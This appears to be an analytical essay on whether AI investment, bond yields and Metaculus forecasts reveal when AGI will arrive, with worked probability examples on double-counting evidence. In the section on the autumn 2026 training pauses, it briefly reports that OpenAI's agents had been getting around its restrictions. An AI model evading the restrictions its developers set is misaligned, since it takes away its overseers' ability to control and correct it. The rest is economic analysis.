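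Several economists have proposed ways in which yields could fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth. Caleb Maresca suggests that if AI enriches people who own shares and threatens everyone else's wages, the second group may want more safe savings. In his model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The simplified theory above would add 18 percentage points to the rate for the same rise in growth. But in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumed that each household's share of AI labor would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, and found that expectations of AI pushed interest rates up. The predicted direction of interest rates therefore depends on assumptions about ownership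 that nobody can yet check.

Ricardo Caballero notes that rich households save a larger share of their income. If an AI boom makes them richer, they have more to invest, and some of it goes into bonds. This explanation doesn't require anyone to expect lower wages. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But then the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that price around the releases.

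Growth may also be the wrong thing to measure. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. In some models, growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease might save more, because they could buy the cure in 2040 but can't buy it today.

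None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that most of the bad news wasn't really bad. They looked at another Metaculus forecast, of whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of this movement happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95 percent by the autumn of 2023 and had little room to rise. Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on a few early releases.

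### Yields rise when the model is free

Most of the models in the study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the companies that own them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify.

| 30-year Treasury bonds, 15 days after release | Change in yield | Probability if there were no effect |
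|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 13–18 basis points | 0.01 or below |
| Open models | Up 11–15 basis points | 0.04–0.08 |
| Difference | 27–30 basis points | Below 0.01 |

The effect was roughly zero when he pooled open and closed models. The rise around open models is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his checks he couldn't statistically distinguish the rise from the normal trend. The difference between open and closed models was more robust.

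This makes it hard to treat bond yields as a measure of when investors expect AGI. Björkegren found that Metaculus forecasts shifted similarly around open and closed releases, while yields moved in opposite directions. He also found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought the AGI date forward and those that pushed it back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found their clearest result in that comparison. Their different samples may explain part of the disagreement. Almost half of Björkegren's releases are open, so opposite effects from open and closed models could cancel out. When he looked at closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more if AGI forecasts had moved earlier, but the estimate was very imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi still found falling yields around the good-news releases after adding 14 open models from Meta and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek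 to their sample, though the result was less statistically significant.

Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many ordinary companies to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would raise interest rates. Investors may also expect the profits from closed models to go to fewer people. Both explanations concern who will use AI and who will profit from it, which could change even if the expected date of AGI stayed the same.

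Bond yields also don't measure AI spending, since they can move when investors buy Treasuries without anyone buying chips. Lower yields make borrowing cheaper, but not by enough to affect AI spending much. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Paying 0.1 percentage points less interest would have saved them about $220 million a year, which is less than they spent on construction and equipment each day. The studies support the view that bond investors notice AI news and, more weakly, that they react to the same surprises as forecasters. They can't show that companies build more data centers when AGI forecasts move earlier.

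### Spending doubled while one forecast slipped

In 2025, Cahn argued that the probability of AGI implied by total spending on data centers was rising, while the probability scientists would reach by reasoning about the technology was falling. He thought only AGI could justify the proposed investments. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) was dead. Altman had begun to talk about a "gentle singularity". Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, was predicting a decade of agents, while others expected AGI in 2027.

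Cahn did not calculate either probability, and his evidence for the second is weak. Sutskever was talking about one training method, which developers have since supplemented with reasoning training. Altman's phrase is more about how the change will feel than when it will come. Only Karpathy clearly forecast a later date. The first probability is even harder to estimate, because companies also spend to serve cloud customers or keep up with rivals.

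But Metaculus forecasts did move in the direction Cahn described over the following year.

| | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" | April 2027 | August 2028 |
| Wait from the time of the forecast | 20 months | 25 months |
| Capex of the five big builders in that year | $381 billion | $755 billion (forecast) |

Over eleven months, the forecast date moved sixteen months later. AGI by this definition was therefore forecast to be further away in July 2026 than it had been a year earlier, while companies were spending twice as much to build the computing power for it.

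In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates earlier. Judged by their forecast, AGI expectations rose along with spending, but judged by Metaculus, the two diverged.

The groups disagree partly because they are predicting different things. A Metaculus question requires one system to pass a list of tests in public. Its date can slip if developers focus on programming agents and nobody builds a system that passes every test. AI Futures is mainly interested in when AI can take over programming and AI research, so longer time horizons on software tasks directly affect its forecast. In 2026, AI improved fastest at the kind of work AI Futures tracks.

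The AI Futures dates come from a few people who publish their reasons when they change their minds, while about 1,800 people have answered the Metaculus question. Its median can shift when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 60 forecasters say 2027 and 40 say 2032, the median is 2027. If 30 newcomers then all say 2032, the median becomes 2032.

AGI forecasts have also moved back and forth every few weeks, while spending has kept rising. The Metaculus date that Andrews and Farboodi used moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13, but annual capex rose steeply in both 2024 and 2025. Spending therefore can't have followed each change in the forecast. At best, the two could share a trend over several years.

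There are signs that spending and AGI forecasts moved together, with spending lagging. The forecast probability that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose steeply in the first half of 2022 and again after ChatGPT appeared that November. The five companies' capex dipped slightly in 2023 and didn't rise sharply until 2024, when the forecast was already above 95 percent. The companies may have been responding to the same evidence as the forecasters but needed a year or more to plan, get approval and obtain chips. They may also have waited for customers to start paying. One rise in each series isn't enough to tell these explanations apart or to rule out coincidence.

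Cahn also described how higher spending could delay AGI. He wrote that the big laboratories offer doctoral students so much money that many leave their research to work on company projects that should pay off within one to three years. If AGI requires a new idea, putting most of the talent and money into one approach could make it arrive later. His argument applies to AGI in ten or twenty years, but has little bearing on forecasts for 2028, which mostly assume that existing methods will be enough.

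### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in one day. Björkegren notes that the sell-off was widely attributed to the release. Investors worried that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed less computing than expected.

A forecaster could take the same news as a reason to expect AGI sooner. If R1's methods halved the computing power needed for a given result, every laboratory could get twice as much from the chips it already had. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, so a doubling equalled about five months of growth. A more efficient method can therefore bring AGI closer even as it lowers a chipmaker's share price.

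It is hard to tell how forecasters responded to R1. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on January 30 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so any of the three models could have caused a shift in AGI forecasts over those weeks.

The five big builders raised their capex by 69 percent that year, although shareholders had feared cuts. Executives may have reasoned that cheaper AI would attract more customers, or they may already have signed contracts for the chips. Either way, someone who lowered an estimate of future computing power because Nvidia's share price fell would soon have had to raise it again.

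### GPT-5, August 2025

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a release that made some people expect AGI later. Many had hoped for an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Cahn lists the model's "incremental progress" among the reasons leading AI thinkers pushed their AGI forecasts later.

Spending did not follow the forecasts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. They spent $207 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to a Financial Times count cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A month after GPT-5's release, Zuckerberg was still arguing that Meta's greater risk was building too slowly.

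The companies could point to revenue and customer demand, which had little to do with GPT-5's test scores. By Cahn's own account, ChatGPT was bringing in more than $12 billion a year and Anthropic more than $5 billion. A cloud company could be disappointed by GPT-5 and still see that customers wanted more computing capacity than it could supply.

Those who kept spending were also right about the technology, at least for the next year. The best score on Epoch's index kept rising about as fast as before, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Some executives may have known that better models were coming. Others would have continued building however well GPT-5 had performed, so the episode is weak evidence that companies forecast AI better than scientists do.

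### The training pauses of autumn 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, it paused their training again, this time until it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.

The news gives forecasters reasons to move their AGI dates both later and earlier. A two-week pause delays AGI by about two weeks, but an open-ended one could delay it much longer, especially if other laboratories joined. However, OpenAI stopped because its agents had been getting around its restrictions, which may point to an earlier date, since a less capable system would have been easier to contain. The Metaculus median of August 2028 is from July, before both pauses, so it doesn't reflect either reason.

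Shareholders took the pauses calmly. The Nasdaq index, which includes most of the big American technology companies, closed at a record on October 6, less than two weeks after news of the second pause. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also moving quickly in October to secure commitments from investors, reportedly aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated since it launched Astra, so they could see the company earning more from a finished model while it paused work on the next.

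Companies barely changed their 2026 budgets. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, and their combined guidance for 2026 went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. The top of the range fell only because Microsoft cut $5 billion because of late deliveries. This is weak evidence about the pauses, because the companies had already spent most of the year's budget by the end of September, and contracts would have made much of the rest hard to cancel. Plans for 2027 are more informative, and they kept growing. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX planned to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

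Technology shares did fall soon afterward, but investors gave other reasons. On November 5, after Democrats won the midterm elections, the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) linked the fall to fears of tougher scrutiny of AI and delays to data centers. In The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors also mentioned higher interest rates and small infrastructure companies struggling to raise money. During the day, Nvidia, which sells chips, fell 9 percent and CoreWeave, which rents them out, fell 12 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet, among the biggest buyers, fell only 2 to 2.5 percent. This suggests that investors expected less construction but hadn't necessarily lost faith in AI.

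Less construction would also matter to AGI forecasts, though perhaps not much. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the capacity that US data centers were expected to add in 2028. Total capacity would fall short by a smaller percentage, because existing data centers would keep running. Even if developers had 30 percent less computing power for training, they would reach any given level of computing power less than three months late, as long as it still grew fivefold a year. The delay would be longer if local opposition kept slowing construction year after year.

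Two weeks later, Anthropic priced 980 million shares in its IPO at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that this was about 19 percent more shares than the company had planned to sell. The price was also higher than it had proposed. The banks handling the sale then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the public part of the offering to $93.5 billion by the time it closed on November 20.

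Investors bought these shares after weeks of headlines about training pauses, and after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress, so they evidently didn't think a slowdown would ruin the company. They had reason to expect strong sales either way, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

Some investors also favored particular parts of the AI industry rather than betting on AI in general. In WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an early Anthropic investor, recommended the offering as one of the best ways to invest in AI applications and said his firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure. Judged by those cuts alone, he would have seemed to be losing confidence in AI.

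The changes in Anthropic's valuation show how little a share price can say about the date of AGI.

| When | Estimated value of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion |
| Late October, after a briefing on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After the sell-off of November 5 | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| November 18, at the offer price | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, at the end of the first day's trading | About $1.8 trillion |

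The Paypers reports the first three figures as prospective buyers' valuations of the company. They may not count exactly the same shares as the last two figures, which include stock options. If the whole value were a bet on AGI with a fixed payoff and a 15 percent discount rate, the fall from $2 trillion to about $1.25 trillion would mean that investors expected AGI more than three years later than they had in early October. The recovery to $1.8 trillion would mean that, within two weeks, they had moved the expected date about two and a half years earlier. AGI forecasts rarely change that much in six weeks, and the reported reasons for the changes in valuation were Anthropic's accounts, an election and strong demand for the shares.

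## How should a forecast treat evidence that also drives spending?

Spending and AGI forecasts often move in different directions from month to month, but over the many years a forecast has to cover, good results attract money, which pays for the research behind the next results. Treating spending growth and technical progress as unrelated therefore makes the range of likely dates too narrow. If investors increased spending only in reaction to results the forecaster has already considered, counting the increase as new evidence makes AGI look closer than the evidence justifies.

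### Why the range of dates should be wider

Many forecasters measure the distance to AGI in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They count it in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Suppose AGI needs four more orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase. Higher spending adds 0.35 a year, equivalent to 2.2-fold growth. Technical progress, meaning better algorithms and cheaper chips, adds 0.45, equivalent to 2.8-fold growth. Then

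years until AGI = 4 ÷ (0.35 + 0.45) = 5

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, or whether more of it would be enough. Suppose also that each rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, so spending has about a two-in-three chance of adding between 0.20 and 0.50 a year. The standard deviation of the combined rate is

√(0.15² + 0.15² + 2 × correlation × 0.15²)

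This comes to 0.21 if the two rates are independent and 0.27 if their correlation is 0.6.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of waiting over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.9 years | 5 years | 7.0 years | 1% |
| 0 | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.6 years | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.5 years | 5 years | 8.8 years | 7% |
| 1 | 3.4 years | 5 years | 9.6 years | 9% |

The median stays at five years because correlation doesn't change the average rate. It only makes the two rates more likely to be high together or low together. But moving from independence to a correlation of 0.6 makes the late end of the range 1.2 years later and the early end only about 0.2 years earlier.

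The late end of the forecast moves further than the early end because the wait is a distance divided by a speed. A 100-mile drive takes two hours at 50 miles an hour. Driving 25 miles an hour slower adds two hours, but driving 25 faster saves only 40 minutes. Someone preparing for the earliest plausible AGI therefore loses little by ignoring the correlation. A lender or a laboratory with ten years of computing bills could lose a lot, because including the correlation more than doubles the chance that the wait exceeds ten years.

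The two rates can be correlated even if investors pay no attention to research results, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence and finds that if growth in compute halves, growth in METR's time horizon halves too. In the example above, halving only the growth from spending would lengthen the wait from 5 to 6.4 years, and halving technical progress as well would lengthen it to ten. The paper rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more computing power. If that happened, a cut in spending would matter much less.

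The correlation could also be negative. A more efficient algorithm might persuade investors to buy fewer chips, as Nvidia's shareholders feared after DeepSeek released R1, or companies might spend more to make up for slow research. A positive correlation seems more likely over several years, but the 0.6 used here is illustrative and was not measured.

The calculation also assumes that a fast or slow rate persists until AGI arrives. If both rates changed at random every year, good and bad years would partly cancel out. The range would be about 4.3 to 5.8 years if the rates were independent and 4.1 to 6.1 years at a correlation of 0.6. Correlation therefore matters most if booms and slumps last. A lasting slump is a realistic concern. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current growth in computing power and investment could continue to 2030, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible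 reasons it might not.

### Counting the same results twice

Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1:3, a probability of 25 percent, that AGI is within reach, meaning that it needs the four orders of magnitude in the example rather than far more. Then a new model produces strong results that are three times as likely if AGI is within reach as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1:1, or 50 percent.

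Next, the big cloud companies announce a surge in capital expenditure. Taken alone, such a surge is twice as likely if AGI is within reach as if it isn't. A forecaster who counts it as separate evidence doubles the odds to 2:1, or 67 percent. But if the companies were only responding to the model's results, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

The same surge in spending can be good evidence for one person and worthless to another. Suppose strong results appear 75 percent of the time if AGI is within reach and 25 percent of the time if it isn't. Companies have no information besides these results, and they announce a surge 75 percent of the time after strong results and 15 percent after weak ones. The overall chance of a surge is then 60 percent if AGI is within reach and 30 percent if it isn't.

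Someone who hears about the surge but hasn't seen the results should therefore double the odds, raising the probability from 25 to 40 percent. Learning that the results were strong should then raise it to 50 percent. The results now have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because the surge was already evidence of them. Someone who sees the results first should go straight to 50 percent and stay there after hearing about the surge, since strong results give a surge a 75 percent chance whether or not AGI is within reach. The order of the news makes no difference, and anyone who ends up at 67 percent has counted the results twice.

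The surge can still bring AGI closer, because it buys computing power. Suppose it gives developers twice as much as the forecaster had expected, and the advantage lasts. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so 3.7 remain instead of 4. If AGI is within reach, the median wait falls from 5 to 4.6 years. With independent rates, the chance that AGI arrives within five years rises from 50 to 61 percent. Ignoring the small chance of AGI within five years on the other view, the overall probabilities are:

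| How the forecaster treats the surge | AGI is within reach | It then arrives within five years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| As computing power only | 50% | 61% | 31% |
| As evidence only | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| As both | 67% | 61% | 41% |

If the companies were only reacting to the results, the correct forecast would be 31 percent. Treating the surge only as evidence gives 33 percent, which is close by coincidence. If higher chip prices absorbed all the extra money, the correct forecast would fall back to 25 percent, but this method would still give 33.

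Only unexpected spending should change the forecast. In the example, the forecaster expected spending to grow 2.2-fold a year. News that it had doubled would then be slightly bad, because developers would have less computing power than the forecast assumed.

A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by including the common cause in the simulation. At a correlation of 0.6, a shared factor, such as how well AI research is going, could account for 60 percent of the variation in each rate. Before the forecaster knows anything about this factor, the range is 3.5 to 8.8 years. If research is going about as well as expected, the range narrows to 4.1 to 6.4 years. The median moves to 7.0 years if research is going one standard deviation worse than expected, and to 3.9 years if it is going one standard deviation better. Each median already includes the change in spending that investors would make in response,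 so a forecaster who knows how research is going shouldn't move the date again when investors announce that change.

### Reading investment as a forecast

Sarma and colleagues describe the AI investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as an implicit forecast of AGI. To show how unusual the scale of this investment is, they compare the companies' spending of more than $300 billion a year with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge in a computer, received over a decade during an earlier AI boom. But Cyc was a single project, and the $300 billion covers infrastructure for four of the world's largest companies, including data centers for ordinary cloud customers.

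They also give three reasons for caution about treating heavy spending as evidence that AGI is near. The companies that invest most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their investments and predictions aren't independent evidence. Companies may also spend because they fear a rival will build AGI first. Finally, a few very rich companies hold most of the capital and have few other investments as attractive. A company with $100 billion to invest and no better use for it might build data centers even if its executives thought AGI was unlikely. All three factors make heavy spending more likely even if AGI is far away.

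The caveats have too little effect on the review's final ratings. Sarma and colleagues rate signals of AGI's timing for robustness, which they define as consistency and independence. They give the top rating to capital investment, growth in computing power, and the shift of AGI forecasts toward earlier dates. All three have been consistent, but they are far from independent, because investment pays for the computing power, some AGI forecasts are calculated from the computing power, and other forecasters read about all of it.

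Suppose each signal alone would double the odds. Three independent signals would then raise a probability of 25 percent to 73 percent. If all three reflected the same news, the probability should rise only to 40 percent. The right figure is probably in between, because each signal also contains some information of its own. The review warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors, and this warning also applies to its top three signals.

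### When the economists cite the forecasters

Forecasts can also serve as evidence, as when Wachter and Wachter use AGI forecasts to support their 50-50 odds of a productivity boom in 2029 and again in 2030. According to their footnote, the Metaculus community's median date for AGI was about 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from late 2026 to 2031 (question 5121, accessed in March 2026).

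The 2028 date and the question number don't seem to match. The number appears to belong to the harder of the site's two AGI questions, about the "first general AI system", whose median in July was October 2032. Sarma and colleagues put Metaculus's AGI median at about 2033 in early 2026. The 2028 date fits the easier question, about "weakly general AI", whose median was still in 2028 in July.

Wachter and Wachter also write that the median fell from about 2060 to 2028 in four years. The 2060 date looks more like a forecast for the harder question, since Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's AGI median was about 2070 in 2020. The 32-year fall may therefore combine the start of one series with the end of another. Forecast dates for AGI did get much earlier over that period, but probably by less than 32 years.

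The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect their estimate that AI equipment has become about 2.7 times more productive, because that estimate comes from spending data. It could affect their growth scenarios, although a date for AGI doesn't translate directly into a chance of a productivity boom. If a later date led them to assume a 20 percent chance of a boom in each year instead of 50 percent, the chance of two further booms would fall from 25 to 4 percent. If GDP in each scenario stayed the same, the average addition to GDP by 2030 would fall from about 26 to 12 percent.

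If a Metaculus forecaster read about the "singularity" scenario and moved their predicted date earlier, they would partly be responding to the site's own earlier forecasts. The 2.7-fold estimate doesn't have this problem, though it still reflects companies' reactions to published results.

### How three forecasting models set spending

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, then projected when a developer could afford it. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, double every two years, and eventually level off at about 1 percent of US GDP. Her median date was around 2050. Her model takes this spending path as an input, so spending doesn't respond to results.

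Later data showed that errors in separate projections can go in the same direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Tom Davidson expected when he built a successor to Cotra's model. Updating both inputs moved the AGI date in Davidson's model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues report that Cotra's own estimates moved earlier for the same two reasons. A forecaster would expect this pattern if the errors were correlated, but it doesn't establish a correlation, because both updates cover the same few years.

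A forecaster can make the same mistake with any model that projects the inputs separately. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, combines separate projections of algorithmic progress and investment in training to estimate when developers will have enough computing power. If a user changes only one projection after good news, the model will understate how much the news matters.

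Epoch's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates spending within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, AI and other investment to make people as well off as possible over time. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. If a user lowers the computing power needed for full automation, the planner has reason to invest more, so lower computing requirements and higher spending go together without the user having to specify a correlation.

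Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reported that the resulting investment might exceed 10 percent of world GDP, though Epoch called this an early result and was still checking its robustness. Ten percent would now be about $12 trillion a year, roughly sixteen times what the five big infrastructure builders are forecast to invest in 2026. Real companies would have a reason to spend less than the model's planner, because they count only the benefits they can charge for rather than benefits to the whole world. They also race each other, which could make them spend more, and *GATE* includes neither rivalry nor market power.

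By default, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will require, so nobody in this version reacts to evidence. An outsider who saw the planner's budget could therefore learn a great deal about when AGI would arrive. They could learn much less from a real budget, because executives have to guess how much computing power automation will require.

An optional addition to the model makes the planner uncertain about how much AI will automate. Suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that AI will stop at 30 percent of tasks, stop at 60 percent, or eventually automate everything. The planner learns nothing until AI reaches 30 percent, because all three possibilities look the same up to that point. Once AI passes 30 percent, the planner rules out the first possibility, and the probability of full automation rises from one-third to one-half. Once AI passes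 60 percent, the planner is certain of full automation. The planner chooses investment again each time the probabilities change.

This addition is the closest any of the three models comes to representing shared evidence, because the same observation changes both what investors believe and what they spend. But full automation turns out to be possible in every simulation, so although the planner may invest too cautiously at first, it never discovers that AI has reached a permanent limit. The addition can therefore delay AGI, but it can't produce a lasting collapse in investment after AI stalls. That omission matters most for the late end of the range.

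The AI Futures Project returned to exogenous inputs, projecting the leading laboratory's computing power and staff in advance. Its model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for AI's growing role in AI development. The group's earlier *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 had the leading company's computing power growing 3.4-fold a year through 2027. It combined 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's supply with 50% annual growth in the leader's share, which couldn't keep growing that fast for long. In December 2025, the group projected slower growth in computing power and staff, and that change alone moved its median date for a superhuman coder about a year later.

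The simulations include some correlations, for example between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at choosing research directions, but they do not model investors' reactions. Kokotajlo wrote that he would take a fourfold rise in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for earlier AGI, and a rise of twofold or less as evidence for later AGI. A forecaster can also use the same revenue to project computing power, because revenue both shows that AI is useful and pays for chips. It would be a mistake to add a third adjustment because companies announced bigger budgets after seeing the revenue.

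| Model | Who decides spending | What good results do to spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | The forecaster, in advance | Nothing, until the forecaster revises it |
| *GATE*, default version | A planner who knows the future | Nothing, because the planner expected them |
| *GATE* with uncertainty | A planner who learns | Raise it if they rule out a limit on AI |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | The forecaster, in advance | Nothing, until the forecaster revises it |

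None of these approaches is best for every purpose. A forecaster can easily check a fixed spending path against actual budgets, which is hard to do with a planner's decisions. But anyone who uses fixed paths should run the model with several, and should pair high-spending paths with faster technical progress more often than random pairing would.

### From spending to belief and back

Suppose technical progress falls short by 0.2 orders of magnitude in one year. If nothing else changes, AGI arrives three months later. Now suppose disappointed investors cut back, so that each shortfall causes another one half as large the following year. The total shortfall is

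0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

and the delay doubles to six months. If each shortfall caused another at least as large, the sum would grow without limit, and one bad year could end the boom. Good news works the same way in reverse, until companies run out of money, chips or power. Long computing contracts slow the reaction to bad news, which gives research time to recover before budgets fall.

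The loop can also lead people to misread the results. Suppose spending adds 0.55 orders of magnitude to effective compute in one year instead of the expected 0.35, while technical progress adds the expected 0.45. The total is 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the new models are better than anyone had forecast. The remaining three orders of magnitude would take 3.75 years at the original rates, or 3 years if spending kept growing at the higher rate.

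A forecaster who looked only at the models might raise their estimate of the rate of technical progress to 0.65. With spending still growing at the higher rate, the wait would then appear to be only 2.5 years. Investors who made the same mistake would raise their budgets again, fund another year of impressive models, and take those models as confirmation. To avoid this, a forecaster has to compare new results with the computing power that went into them. Only results that are better than expected for that computing power are evidence of faster technical progress.

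Wachter and Wachter build a similar reaction into their scenarios by assuming that one productivity boom makes people think another is more likely. They offer two justifications, that a boom is real evidence about how often booms occur and that people give too much weight to recent events. Only the first would be a good reason for a forecaster to follow investors.

A surge in investment may also reveal little about what comes next. In their simplest calculation, where companies adjust their equipment immediately, investment rises from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $1,715 billion in 2028 because companies now see a 50 percent chance of a boom the following year. If the boom comes, they invest $5,758 billion in 2029, and if it doesn't, they invest $741 billion. Spending in 2028 is the same in both cases, so an outsider couldn't tell from it which was coming.

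A forecast can also become a target. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. Chipmakers then used it to coordinate research and investment, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AGI date could have some of the same effect if laboratories and chip suppliers planned around it. But chipmakers had a precise target and could measure progress toward it, while AI developers don't agree on what AGI is. A shared date could therefore help coordinate chip purchases more easily than the discovery of whatever else AGI may need.

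### What investors might know that forecasters don't

Spending adds evidence about AI if investors have seen something that forecasters haven't. The heads of AI labs see unreleased models, and a cloud company that owns part of a lab may hear about them too. Most lenders and shareholders don't have this access.

Suppose a forecaster has already seen strong public results and puts the chance that AGI is within reach at 50 percent. Three-quarters of the companies setting budgets have no private information, and 75 percent of them raise spending whether or not AGI is within reach. The remaining quarter have seen an unreleased model, and 95 percent of them raise spending if AGI is within reach, compared with 55 percent if it isn't. A company chosen at random then has an 80 percent chance of raising spending if AGI is within reach and a 70 percent chance if it isn't. Its decision to spend more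 should raise the forecaster's estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. If the forecaster knew that the company had seen the model, the same decision should raise the estimate to 63 percent.

A forecaster learns more from a company's decision not to raise spending than from a decision to raise it. With the same numbers, learning that a randomly chosen company had decided not to raise spending would lower the probability from 50 to 40 percent. Cloud customers and rivals give companies reasons to build regardless of their views on AGI, so holding back after strong public results is more surprising than spending more. The forecaster would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as the late deliveries behind Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October.

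Investors' private information may also have little to do with AGI. A cloud company knows how much computing its customers have ordered and which customers are behind on payments. This information can justify a new data center without indicating whether the next model can do research on its own.

Forecasters sometimes have private information too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had some, and that it pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. If forecasters and investors hear about the same unreleased model from people at the same laboratory, those forecasters learn nothing new from a later rise in spending, though the public may.

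A researcher could test whether spending reflects private information by first predicting each company's spending from public test results, revenue, interest rates and existing contracts. If companies that spent more than predicted later released or gained access to surprisingly good models, investors probably knew something the public didn't. The test would have to account for the extra computing power, which could have improved the models by itself. With only a handful of large companies and a few years of heavy spending, it could detect only a very strong effect.
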